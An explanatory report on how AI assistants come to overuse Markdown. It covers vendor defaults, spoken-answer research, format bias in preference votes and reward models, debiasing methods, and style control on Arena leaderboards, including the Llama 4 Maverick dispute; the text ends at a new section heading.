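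OpenAI's default has changed between models. According to its GPT-5 prompting guide, as quoted in the forum post *FYI*, GPT-5 did not use Markdown in its final API answers by default, because some developers' applications could not render it. The guide included a prompt for developers who wanted to turn formatting on. The Model Spec's general default, however, was to use Markdown unless otherwise specified.

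The plain default also caused problems. In *The stupid decision to remove markdowns from the GPT-5 API's JSON response*, a developer complains that an update stripped from the replies the Markdown their program used to build a styled page, breaking a display that had taken a lot of work. Any default OpenAI chose would be wrong for somebody, and changing it without warning hurts developers who relied on the old one.

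A system prompt instruction to use Markdown did not always keep working. Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* quotes OpenAI's warning that models sometimes follow such an instruction less well as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI suggested repeating it every three to five user messages. One developer in *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5* called this "kind of awkward", and another still wanted dependable formatting. The ChatGPT user whose numbered lists came back after about three messages had the reverse complaint, but in both cases the model seems to have drifted back to its usual style.

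OpenAI's later guides give more advice on reducing formatting. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* offers a prompt that makes plain paragraphs the default for conversation, explanations and reports, with headers and bullets only where they help or the user asks for them. *Using GPT-6* also supplies a prompt for prose, and notes that GPT-6 Astra "tends to use lists, tables and Markdown" to make answers easy to scan. A developer who had built a text-message service around GPT-5's plain default could therefore start sending asterisks to customers after upgrading.

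The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct by default, and recommends prompting it to consider the audience when it drafts emails and messages. The guide has no section on Markdown and no advice about repeating formatting instructions. OpenAI's main API now places the field for general instructions after the conversation, so a request for plain text there sits close to the new answer. This may affect the fading problem, though OpenAI doesn't present it as a fix. To save money, OpenAI recommends putting reusable instructions at the start of the conversation instead, where older instructions seem to have lost their effect.

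### Stripping, prompting and training

The simplest way to get rid of Markdown is to delete the symbols after the model has finished. This works every time, even when the model doesn't follow instructions to avoid Markdown. Deleting every asterisk can turn `rm *.tmp` into a different command, but a program that properly parses Markdown avoids most such mistakes. Deleting the symbols may be enough for a short answer sent as a text message. When the answer is read aloud, the listener still hears a ten-item list with stray labels and missing connections between points.

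Describing the medium in the prompt changes the writing as well as the formatting. Cho and colleagues based a prompt on advice for radio journalists, such as using simple sentences and avoiding too many names and numbers. They also banned lists and parentheses, and told the model to give only the first three to five steps of a long procedure before checking whether the user was ready for more. With this prompt, GPT-4's average answer fell from 182 words to 37, or from over a minute of speech to about 15 seconds. The average number of unpronounceable characters fell from 35 to less than one.

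They also trained two smaller models, OLMo and Falcon, on over 20,000 preference pairs from people who had only heard the answers. Training and prompting worked best together. OLMo's answers averaged 211 words at first, 175 after training alone, and 96 when the researchers added the prompt and some examples. Falcon's answers were already short, and listeners preferred its best version even though it was slightly longer than the original (51 words against 45), so brevity was only part of what they liked.

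Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a hybrid Japanese model. They trained it on pairs in which the better answer suited speech, and had another language model score its replies from 1 to 5, where 3 meant accurate but in a written style and 4 meant natural spoken Japanese. The original model scored 2.91. A spoken-style prompt raised the score only to 2.94, and training alone raised it to 2.97, but the two together raised it to 3.44. The prompt alone cut the answers from 326 words to 66 and removed most of the unpronounceable characters, so the low score suggests that it also cut things people needed. Training slightly lowered the model's score on written tasks, from 3.97 to 3.78. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 34 spoken test questions.

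Answering in plain spoken language can also make a model worse at hard problems. Woo and colleagues compared several ways of getting spoken answers from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one, the model works through the problem in its usual written style, and a second, smaller model turns the result into speech.

| Method | School maths correct | College science correct | Words per maths answer |
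|---|---|---|---|
| Usual step-by-step answer | 92.7% | 50.7% | 154 |
| Prompt for speech | 87.6% | 45.1% | 87 |
| Training for speech | 68.7% | 22.0% | 45 |
| Rewriting after the full answer | 93.2% | 47.4% | 42 |
| Rewriting as the answer arrives | 92.7% | 47.3% | 44 |

Training did so badly because the model learned to produce short spoken summaries directly, skipping the working that leads to a correct answer. Prompting was safer, but with GPT-4o mini it cut accuracy on the science questions from 55.6% to 34.5%. The prompted models also tended to go back to writing out long steps when a question was difficult. Models that reason in a hidden draft before they answer should have less trouble with this, because they can do the working in any format and keep the spoken part short.

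Rewriting kept nearly all the accuracy but added a delay. The system took about 8 seconds to start composing speech if it waited for the whole answer, and 2.7 seconds if it rewrote the answer piece by piece. Listeners rated samples of the rewritten answers higher overall on factual questions (4.2 to 4.3 out of 5, against 3.5 for the usual style), but about the same on school maths. For a quick factual question, a good prompt did as well as rewriting and needed no second model. Rewriting is more worthwhile when the question takes substantial reasoning and the listener only needs the result.

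## How human preferences and reward models favour formatted answers

Most preference pairs come from people who read two answers on a screen, though developers can train an assistant on what listeners like. These readers choose the more formatted answer more often than not. Researchers call this preference format bias when the two answers have equal content. The bias is moderate in ordinary votes and becomes a strong habit in the assistant mainly because training amplifies it.

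### How votes become scores

A reward model gives each answer a single number. To learn these numbers from votes, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

    P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))
                 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

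where exp(x) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the votes people actually cast as high a probability as possible.

Suppose judges compare two answers to a question about fixing a mortgage rate. A's explanation is slightly worse than B's, by 0.3 points, but its bullets and bold lead-ins add 0.5 points. A therefore leads by 0.2 points and wins about 55% of the time, making the worse explanation the favourite. Without the formatting, A would win about 43% of the time, so the formatting changes the outcome of roughly one vote in eight.

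If the two explanations were equally good, the 0.5 would give A 62% of the votes, and judges would still choose the plain answer more than a third of the time. But a reward model that had learned the 0.5 perfectly would score A higher every time. A training procedure that uses only which score is higher would therefore always favour A, even though the judges preferred it only moderately.

### Identical answers with and without the formatting

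*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, September 2024), the first broad study of this problem, began with existing collections of votes. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In a collection judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, and GPT-4's preference was typically stronger. These figures can't show that formatting caused the wins, because the answers differed in other ways too.

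The researchers built pairs of answers that differed in a single pattern, such as bold text. They collected answers from seven open models to Chatbot Arena prompts, picked out those that contained the pattern, and removed it to make a second version. They made 200 pairs for each pattern and had GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models judge them. A judge with no format bias would favour each version about half the time.

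GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. The paper reports 75.75% for lists, but its detailed results (44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses) give 71%. GPT-4 Turbo called more than half of the list pairs a tie and nearly always chose the list in the rest. Five of the six open models favoured bold in at least 77.5% of pairs. Their results for lists ranged from no preference to 93.5%.

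Formatting could also reverse a ranking. One prompt was to calculate the length of the shadow cast by a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers gave 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous one higher. When the researchers bolded some words in the other answer, GPT-4 ranked that one first.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 judged the responses, and deleted every pair that contained the pattern they were testing. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version always won.

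| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. The first 100 or so produced most of the effect for lists. The two answers in each added pair differed only in the pattern, so 500 ordinary pairs favouring lists would probably have a weaker effect. Still, a developer who only spot-checks a dataset could easily miss a few hundred pairs.

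### How training enlarges the bias

A biased reward model affects users only when a developer uses it to choose answers or train the assistant. The simplest use is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the assistant unchanged. The assistant writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With a reward model trained on extra pairs for both bold and lists, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as *n* increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

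Two other methods change the policy itself. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), Zhang and colleagues had the policy write five answers to each prompt and the reward model score them. Training then made the best answer more likely relative to the worst. The offline version collects all the best-worst pairs before training starts. The iterative version trains on a third of the prompts, has the updated policy write answers to the next third, and repeats. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy in smaller steps, with new answers written and scored throughout training.

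The starting point was a small Llama model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. It used lists fairly often and bold almost never.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | School maths correct | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
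| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

The iterative version became about as biased after its first 20,000 pairs as the offline version did after 60,000, and its bias then kept growing. In each round, the reward model scored new answers, many of them more formatted than those in the previous round, so the policy could keep learning which features earned the bonus.

Other results suggest that the planted pairs were not the only cause of the formatting. In a separate DPO test, the reward model trained on the filtered data, which had no planted pairs, also increased formatting. Other researchers had trained two models from the same starting point on larger collections of ordinary preference data. Those models put lists in 49% and 57% of their answers, and one used bold in 41.5%, a much higher share than any model in the planted experiment.

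The last two columns of the table help to explain why training changes format so readily. Maths and coding scores moved by a few points in either direction, while the share of answers with bold text rose from almost nothing to a quarter. A policy that already uses lists in 27% of its answers will often produce answers both with and without lists in five attempts at the same prompt. The reward model can then score the lists higher, and the policy needs only a few extra characters to produce them again. But if the policy can't do a sum, all five attempts may be wrong, and it can't learn the right method from comparing them. Scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, did rise sharply, from 10% to 33% with iterative DPO. However, the judge was GPT-4, and the benchmark adjusts for length but not for formatting, so some of the gain may come from the bias towards formatted answers.

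The mathematics of these methods also tends to amplify a preference. Both PPO and DPO maximise the score minus a penalty, scaled by a coefficient η, for moving away from the starting model. If two answers differ in score by *b*, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds between them by exp(*b*/η). Zhang and colleagues used an η of 0.1 for DPO. With the 0.5 bonus from the mortgage example, the factor is exp(5), or about 148, which would raise a model's use of lists from 27% to 98% of answers. Real training stops far short of this ideal, as the table shows, and a real bonus varies from answer to answer. But the formula shows that continued training pushes the share of answers with lists well past the 62% of judges who liked the list.

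### How the context is lost

A reward model receives the prompt as well as the answer, so it could learn that lists suit packing advice and spoil a condolence letter. Whether it does depends on the human preference votes it is trained on. Suppose 90% of the prompts in a dataset are requests for information, where the answer with a list wins 65% of the time, and 10% are personal conversations, where it loses 65% of the time. The list then wins 62% of all votes. A reward model that learns one general bonus for lists will predict most votes correctly, but it will also score the list higher in every personal conversation. To do better, it has to learn the exception from a tenth of the data, where the votes are also noisy.

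*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that across six widely used datasets, five to ten simple concepts account for much of the signal about which answers people prefer. The paper's example of such a concept is "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". A reward model can become much more accurate by learning rules like this before it learns when headers are out of place.

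People's preferences also vary with where the votes are collected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) found that Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM, two datasets of conversations with AI assistants, tended to vote against them. Developers often pool such datasets, and the reward model is then trained on the prompts and pairs of answers without any record of whether the judge was a Reddit user or a paid annotator.

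Preference pairs also don't record how the answers were displayed, which is usually as rendered Markdown in a wide window. When the trained assistant later writes a text message, its formatting habits come from the choices of annotators who never saw the raw asterisks. Broukhim and colleagues found that readers' votes are a poor guide for spoken answers too.

### Whether people simply like formatting

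All this may simply mean that people like lists and companies provide them. The evidence for that view is stronger than critics of bullet points might expect.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features of answers: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. To test structure, the researchers took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to be more structured. GPT-4o then rewrote the structured version back into a plain one, so that both versions had been rewritten and neither had an advantage from rewriting alone. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

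The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and the human majority chose it about as often. Model and human preferences differed on only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. The average rate was 39.4%, and the rates for jargon and vagueness were over 50%. The reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of the length pairs, while people favoured it in only 33.7%.

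Two details of the experiment inflate the human figure. It counts the majority choice of three people, which exaggerates individual preferences. If each person independently chose the list 75% of the time, the majority would choose it 84% of the time. The questions were also short requests that often suit a list, like the paper's example about the health benefits of exercise. In the ordinary votes used to train these reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers had a list, the one with the list won 65.5% of the time. That is still a clear preference, but the answers in those votes also differed in content, which often mattered more.

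Voters on Chatbot Arena also tend to prefer formatted answers. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model label which of two answers showed more of a given trait, then measured how well each trait matched the winners of 10,000 votes from 2024. On their scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the answer with more of the trait always wins. Structured formatting had the highest value of any trait, at 0.17, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. If formatting had differed in every pair, 0.17 would mean that the more formatted answer won 58.5% of the time. The study can't separate the effect of formatting from that of traits that usually accompany it, such as length. Correctness may have scored lower because voters can't always check facts, whereas they can see formatting at a glance.

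The same researchers compared types of judge on a dataset called MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had all judged the same pairs. Structured formatting scored 0.22 and 0.23 in two sets of expert votes, 0.25 and 0.26 in the non-experts' votes, and 0.29 in GPT-4 Turbo's. The differences are small, and the experts clearly liked structure too. But the order would make sense if judges partly use formatting as a substitute for assessing the content, since experts need that substitute less. A developer who replaces human judges with a language model to save money also gets somewhat more format bias.

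The objection is largely right about short factual questions on a screen, and the taste for lists did not originate with reward models. But this does not justify using lists everywhere, because the votes that support the objection come mostly from situations where lists do well. The objection also overlooks the minority. If 38% of people would prefer a plain answer to some question, an assistant that always chooses the higher-scoring answer will give all of them the list.

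### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved since 2024, so later tests matter more for current assistants. Several of these tests use RM-Bench, which pairs right answers with wrong ones. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a language model rewrites each detailed Markdown answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but in plain text and the other short. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in the Hard ones. A reward model that judged only content would do equally well on both.

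*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1. Their average accuracy was 88% on the Easy comparisons, 74% when both answers had the same style, and 46% on the Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style and guessing would score 50%. The worst model scored 33.9% on Hard. Length accounts for some of the drop, because only one of the three Hard comparisons sets plain text against Markdown at the same level of detail.

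*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested five reward models on real votes, without rewriting any answers. It used 1,000 pairs of answers drawn from 140,000 Arena votes, leaving out code and longer conversations. In each pair, the person had chosen the shorter answer, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much Markdown. On average, the reward models scored the person's choice higher in only 32.8% of pairs, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

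In these pairs, a person rejected a longer answer with at least as much formatting, and the typical reward model would usually have chosen it. The pairs were selected as exceptions, so the result doesn't mean that reward models are wrong two-thirds of the time. It also doesn't separate length from formatting, and length may account for more of the effect. On the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench, the same five models did much worse on chat prompts than on other kinds. They averaged 26% on chat, against 85% on safety prompts, where the right answer often depends on whether to refuse and style gives less of an advantage.

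### Attempts to remove the bias

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the formatting bias. The first was to delete every training pair in which an answer had bold text or a list. The second was to give the reward model two scoring heads, the parts that turn its internal representation of an answer into a number. One head is meant to score quality and the other formatting. During training, the sum of their scores is used to predict the votes, while a penalty discourages the quality score from correlating with the number of bold words or list items and encourages the formatting score to do so. After training, only the quality score is meant to be used.

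| Remedy | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scoring heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The four columns on the right give accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, after the researchers removed pairs that formatting might have decided. Deletion removed the bias but also 57% of the data, and accuracy fell in all four categories. Two heads removed about as much bias with almost no loss of accuracy. An early version did badly with bold text. Fewer than 2% of answers contained it, so many training batches had none, and the penalty became unstable. The researchers fixed this by grouping the pairs that had bold text and skipping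 the penalty for batches without any.

Fixing one bias can leave another in place or make it worse. OffsetBias is a reward model that its developers had retrained to correct several biases other than those towards bold and lists. In Zhang and colleagues' pairs, it favoured bold less than its predecessor did (77.5% against 95.5%) but favoured lists more (84% against 68.5%).

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to reduce reward models' preference for lists by training them on counterfactual pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a list, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer as a list, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. The same approach worked well for vagueness and jargon, where disagreement with people fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With only 100 test pairs, that rise could be due to chance,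 but the likely reason is that the reward models had already been choosing structured answers about as often as people did, and the new pairs trained them to do it less.

Other researchers edit the reward model after it has been trained. Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which a person can interpret. They compared 500 answers with and without Markdown, found ten features that responded reliably to the Markdown, and switched them off during scoring. One feature they identified responds to the double asterisks around bold text. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on the Easy ones, which closed about 30% of the gap between them. It fell by only one point on pairs with equal style. A cruder method, subtracting the average difference between the formatted and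 plain versions, left overall accuracy not far above guessing.

Liu and colleagues adjusted only the last step, in which a reward model combines its internal values into a score. For each dataset, they ranked seven attributes, including length and formatting, by their effect on the scores, and reduced the weight of up to four of them. Agreement with people on the 1,000 exceptional pairs rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, while two methods that required retraining reached only about 37%. Random guessing would achieve about 50%, although in one model agreement rose to nearly 70%.

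They also trained small policies with an edited reward model, which few of these studies do. With the original reward model, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331. With the edited one, they averaged 285 words, and Claude Sonnet 5, as an independent judge, rated them slightly higher (4.53 out of 10 against 4.29). The researchers didn't report how much formatting the answers had, so the experiment shows that the edit restrains length in practice, but not whether it reduces lists and headers.

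Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leading one on a public ranking, on school maths problems with a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong one. An older model rewarded wordiness. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, penalised it, and were more likely to score a wrong answer above a right one if the right one was wordy. Fein and colleagues did not test Markdown, but training a reward model not to favour lists could similarly lead it to penalise them where they are useful, such as in a recipe with numbered steps.

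Most of these methods are limited by how they measure formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by counting double asterisks, and the two-headed model relies on similar counts. These counts don't distinguish a bolded drug dosage from the bolded word "Communication" in advice about a sister. The two-headed model also reduces the preference for lists to nearly 50%, the point at which a reward model is indifferent to them. That indifference is an improvement for condolence letters but not for assembly instructions.

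Counterfactual pairs could in principle teach a reward model when a list is better than prose, if the list won in some pairs and lost in others. For example, the same two versions of some advice on moving house could appear twice in the training data. The list would win when the user wants something to tick off on the day, and the paragraph would win when the user asks over text whether they've left it too late to start packing. A reward model couldn't get both pairs right by always favouring or always penalising lists, so it would have to use the prompt. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs contained only cases where the list lost.

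## Public leaderboards and the effect of style on rankings

Public leaderboards made companies compete for the same kind of vote that each used internally to train its reward models. Answers that appealed to voters helped a model rank higher.

The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard, using 9.2 million votes.

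### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names the site hides. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this a battle. The visitor votes for an answer and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, so a famous brand gets no direct advantage.

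Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. Reward models use the same formula to score single answers, but Arena gives each assistant model one score, fitted to all its wins and losses. The scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a model with a 400-point lead is favored to win by ten to one.

A model with a small lead on this scale is expected to win only slightly more than half of its battles against the model below it. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-placed model by 7 points, which implies it would win about 51% of their battles. It led the fifteenth-placed model by 34 points, which implies about 55%. When models are this close, a habit that wins a few extra votes in every hundred can lift a model by a dozen places.

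Formatting is an easy way to seek those votes, and developers have good reason to want them. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated on these scores. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a company to enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, and Arena privately shares the results and conversation data. A company that releases the variant with the most votes is selecting for whatever voters like, so its models may come to use more bullets even if nobody there decides to add them.

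Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a rival leaderboard in which people compare answers in the middle of their own conversations. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text, while Scale AI's chat window displayed other models' Markdown as formatted text. Both models tended to rank lower, which Scale AI took as a sign that users strongly prefer formatted answers.

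### How style control works

LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment called style control in *Does style matter?* (August 2024). Style control adds four features of each answer to the ranking formula: its length in tokens and the number of headers, lists and bold phrases it contains.

For each feature, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum:

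    difference = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescales the four differences so that their weights can be compared. The probability that A wins becomes

    P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)))

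where s_A and s_B are the models' scores, z₁ to z₄ are the rescaled differences, and w₁ to w₄ are the weights. A computer finds the scores and weights together, by looking for the values that best fit all the votes. This is possible because a model's answers vary. If the same model tends to win more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the fit gives length a positive weight instead of raising the model's score. The style-controlled ranking uses the scores and leaves out the style terms.

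These are the weights that LMSYS estimated in 2024:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose a model called Ornate wins 55% of its battles against a model called Plain. Ornate's answers have 400 tokens and Plain's have 200, so the difference divided by the sum is one third. Suppose this is a typical gap across all votes, so rescaling turns it into 1. Ornate also leads by 1 on each Markdown feature after rescaling.

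Ornate's 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.201 in the formula, or 35 Arena points. The style terms add up to 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323. Subtracting them leaves Ornate at −0.122, which is 21 points behind Plain. The adjusted scores predict that Ornate would win only 47% of battles between answers of the same length and formatting. Length accounts for about three quarters of the adjustment, and the three kinds of formatting together account for only 13 points.

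Automatic benchmarks had made a similar correction earlier. AlpacaEval's length correction divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which flattens out, so a gap of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and a gap of three becomes 0.995. This limits how much very long answers can affect the correction, but a gap of 100 tokens counts the same between two short answers as between two long ones. Correcting for length also leaves a larger problem with such benchmarks. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of quality.

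### What changed in the 2024 ranking

Style control moved some well-known models a long way. The ranks below include ties.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before LMSYS adjusted its scores for style, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini were tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users considered much better. On a separate ranking for hard prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh. A version of ChatGPT stayed first on the overall list however LMSYS adjusted the scores.

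LMSYS called length the dominant factor and Markdown secondary, which fits the weights. But adjusting for Markdown alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, while adjusting for length alone raised it two. A small average weight can still matter to a model whose formatting is unusual, and Claude models of that period used few headers and little bold. Part of the gain from the Markdown adjustment probably comes from length, though, because answers with more list items are usually longer. When the formula leaves out length, the Markdown features pick up some of its effect, which is why the weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included.

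A model's rank can depend on what the ranking adjusts for. In 2025, o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for Markdown alone. It went back to ninth when the company also adjusted for length and for how long each answer took to load.

### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

In April 2025, Meta released two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. The downloadable Maverick was a different model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that testers saw large differences between Maverick's performance on LMArena and elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

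LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Many of the models ranked between the two versions had nearly equal scores, so the thirty-place gap overstates the difference in quality, but a customer choosing from the list would still have been badly misled.

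LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It said Meta's reading of the leaderboard's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to change the policy. Meta had partly disclosed the customisation by ending the model's name in "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality elsewhere on early technical problems and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Mark Zuckerberg later said the released model "has no tuning for that at all" (quoted by Willison).

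Style control accounted for only part of the difference. With it on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, still far above the released one, so voters must also have liked something other than length, headers, lists and bold.

Later that month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues tested tone as one possible explanation in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). They added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of each answer to the formula. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the resulting ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emojis had a weight of almost zero, so the experimental Maverick's emojis probably didn't win votes by themselves.

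Arena now requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and removes the model if the two differ. The policy still allows private testing of several variants, so a company can tune a model for voters as long as it releases that model. The released Maverick ranked 260th in November 2026.

### Style control in 2026

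Style control has since become a normal part of Arena's rankings. The company's *FAQ* mentions it as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes it easy to add features. According to the announcement of the *Arena Leaderboard Dataset*, the text, vision, search and document leaderboards each have a version with style control and one without.

Text rankings seem to be adjusted for style by default. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary formula because style had different effects there, which implies that other leaderboards defaulted to style control. Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In May 2026 it added a term for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in some battles, and another for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier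 part of the conversation.

The most recent weights that Arena has published as numbers appear to be those of Chen and colleagues from April 2025: 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold. These are close to the 2024 weights, and LMArena (2025) described the weights as fairly stable in data up to July 2025. Voters' taste for length and formatting seems to have changed little during that period, though models and their habits have changed a great deal since.

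In an independent analysis of 140,000 votes, Andy Liu (2026) built a model that used only style features. It ranked a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the outcome therefore depends on other things, presumably including the quality of the answer.

### What the adjustment can and cannot correct

The weights measure how strongly style correlates with winning, and LMSYS acknowledged that this doesn't establish cause. A model that works through a maths problem step by step will write a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. Voters may reward the correct result, but the formula can attribute the win to length, in which case style control would remove points that the model had earned.

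Scale AI's leaderboard formula gave a positive weight to loading time, as if people preferred slower answers. Scale AI suspects that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that the formula may be missing some other cause. The weights for headers and lists may also reflect a missing cause. The experiments with rewritten answers avoid this problem, and they found a much stronger preference for lists than a weight of 0.03 suggests. However, the two kinds of result are hard to compare because both answers in an ordinary battle often have formatting.

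Whether a leaderboard should adjust for style depends on what it is meant to measure, since a well-made table can be part of a good answer. LMSYS itself wrote that what counts as a confounder, a distorting factor to be removed, is partly a matter of interpretation. The unadjusted ranking is a better guide to which model voters will like with its default formatting, while the adjusted ranking is more useful to a developer who plans to specify the format.

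The formula gives each feature a single weight for all the prompts in a ranking, like a reward model with one general bonus for lists. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. This is probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them, so the result doesn't mean that assistants should generally be ruder.

Style control gives developers a fairly sensible incentive. A developer who adds lists everywhere should gain nothing on average, because the formula subtracts about as much as the lists add to the score. Lists that voters like more than usual still help, and lists that voters dislike hurt more than before, because the formula subtracts the usual benefit from them too. But the weights for formatting are so small that the penalty for a misplaced list is slight, and a model that already uses too many lists can keep its rank without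 changing.

Correcting a ranking for style also leaves the votes unchanged, and developers can use those votes for training. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025 record which answer won and store the Markdown and token counts separately. A developer could use those counts to correct a reward model, but one who trains on the winners alone will still teach the assistant to favor lists.

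## How rubrics and checklists reward long, itemised answers

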